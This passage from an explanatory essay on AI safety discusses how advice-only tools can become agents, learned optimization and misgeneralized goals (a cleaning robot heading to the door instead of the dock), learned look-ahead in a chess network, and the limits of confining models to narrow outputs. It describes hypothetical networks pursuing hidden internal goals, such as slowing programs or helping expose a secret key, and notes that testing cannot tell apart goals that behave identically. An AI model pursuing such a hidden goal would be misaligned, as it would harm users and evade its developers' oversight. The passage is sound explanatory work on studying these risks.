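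Restricting a model to giving advice offers little protection if people act on the advice automatically. Hatfield-Dodds describes how someone could repeatedly ask a harmless tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and run those commands. This turns the tool into an agent without any change to the model.

### Learned optimization and narrow outputs

The look-ahead in Leela's network bears on a concern about learned optimization that Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019. Training searches for weights that score well, and it may find a network that also searches, by comparing possible actions against some internal goal. Because training rewards what the network does, that goal only has to produce good behavior in the training situations.

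Suppose a cleaning robot learns in apartments where the charging dock is always beside the front door, so "return to the dock" and "return to the door" earn the same reward. In an apartment with the dock in the kitchen, a robot that learned the second goal would plan a good route to the front door. A better planner would get it there faster without correcting the goal.

Leela's network shows that ordinary training can produce look-ahead that nobody programmed, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* mentions learned optimization as a possible source of new risks. But look-ahead is only part of what Hubinger and colleagues describe, and none of the chess studies found an internal goal that conflicted with winning. Results from a chess network also may not apply to language models.

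Confinement completely addresses this concern when all the available choices are acceptable. Even if LLVM's inlining network somehow had a goal of its own, it could only output yes or no. The compiled program would behave like its source either way, because the proof of this doesn't depend on the network's reasons.

A narrow output isn't enough by itself, however. A yes or no can decide whether a bank grants a loan or a hospital sends a patient home, and the wrong answer does harm. KataGo picks one point on a Go board at a time, and attackers still found ways to make it lose. The compiler is protected because both answers are always acceptable, but even there a network with its own goal could make a program slow or help expose a secret key.

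Confinement also works best for the systems where the concern is least pressing. LLVM's first inlining policies received 11 numbers as input, and one of these policies had fewer than 1,500 weights, which leaves little room for an internal search. The systems most likely to plan internally are large, general networks that write text and code, and no shell can guarantee that all their outputs are acceptable. Their developers must rely much more on testing, which can't distinguish two goals that produce the same behavior in every test.
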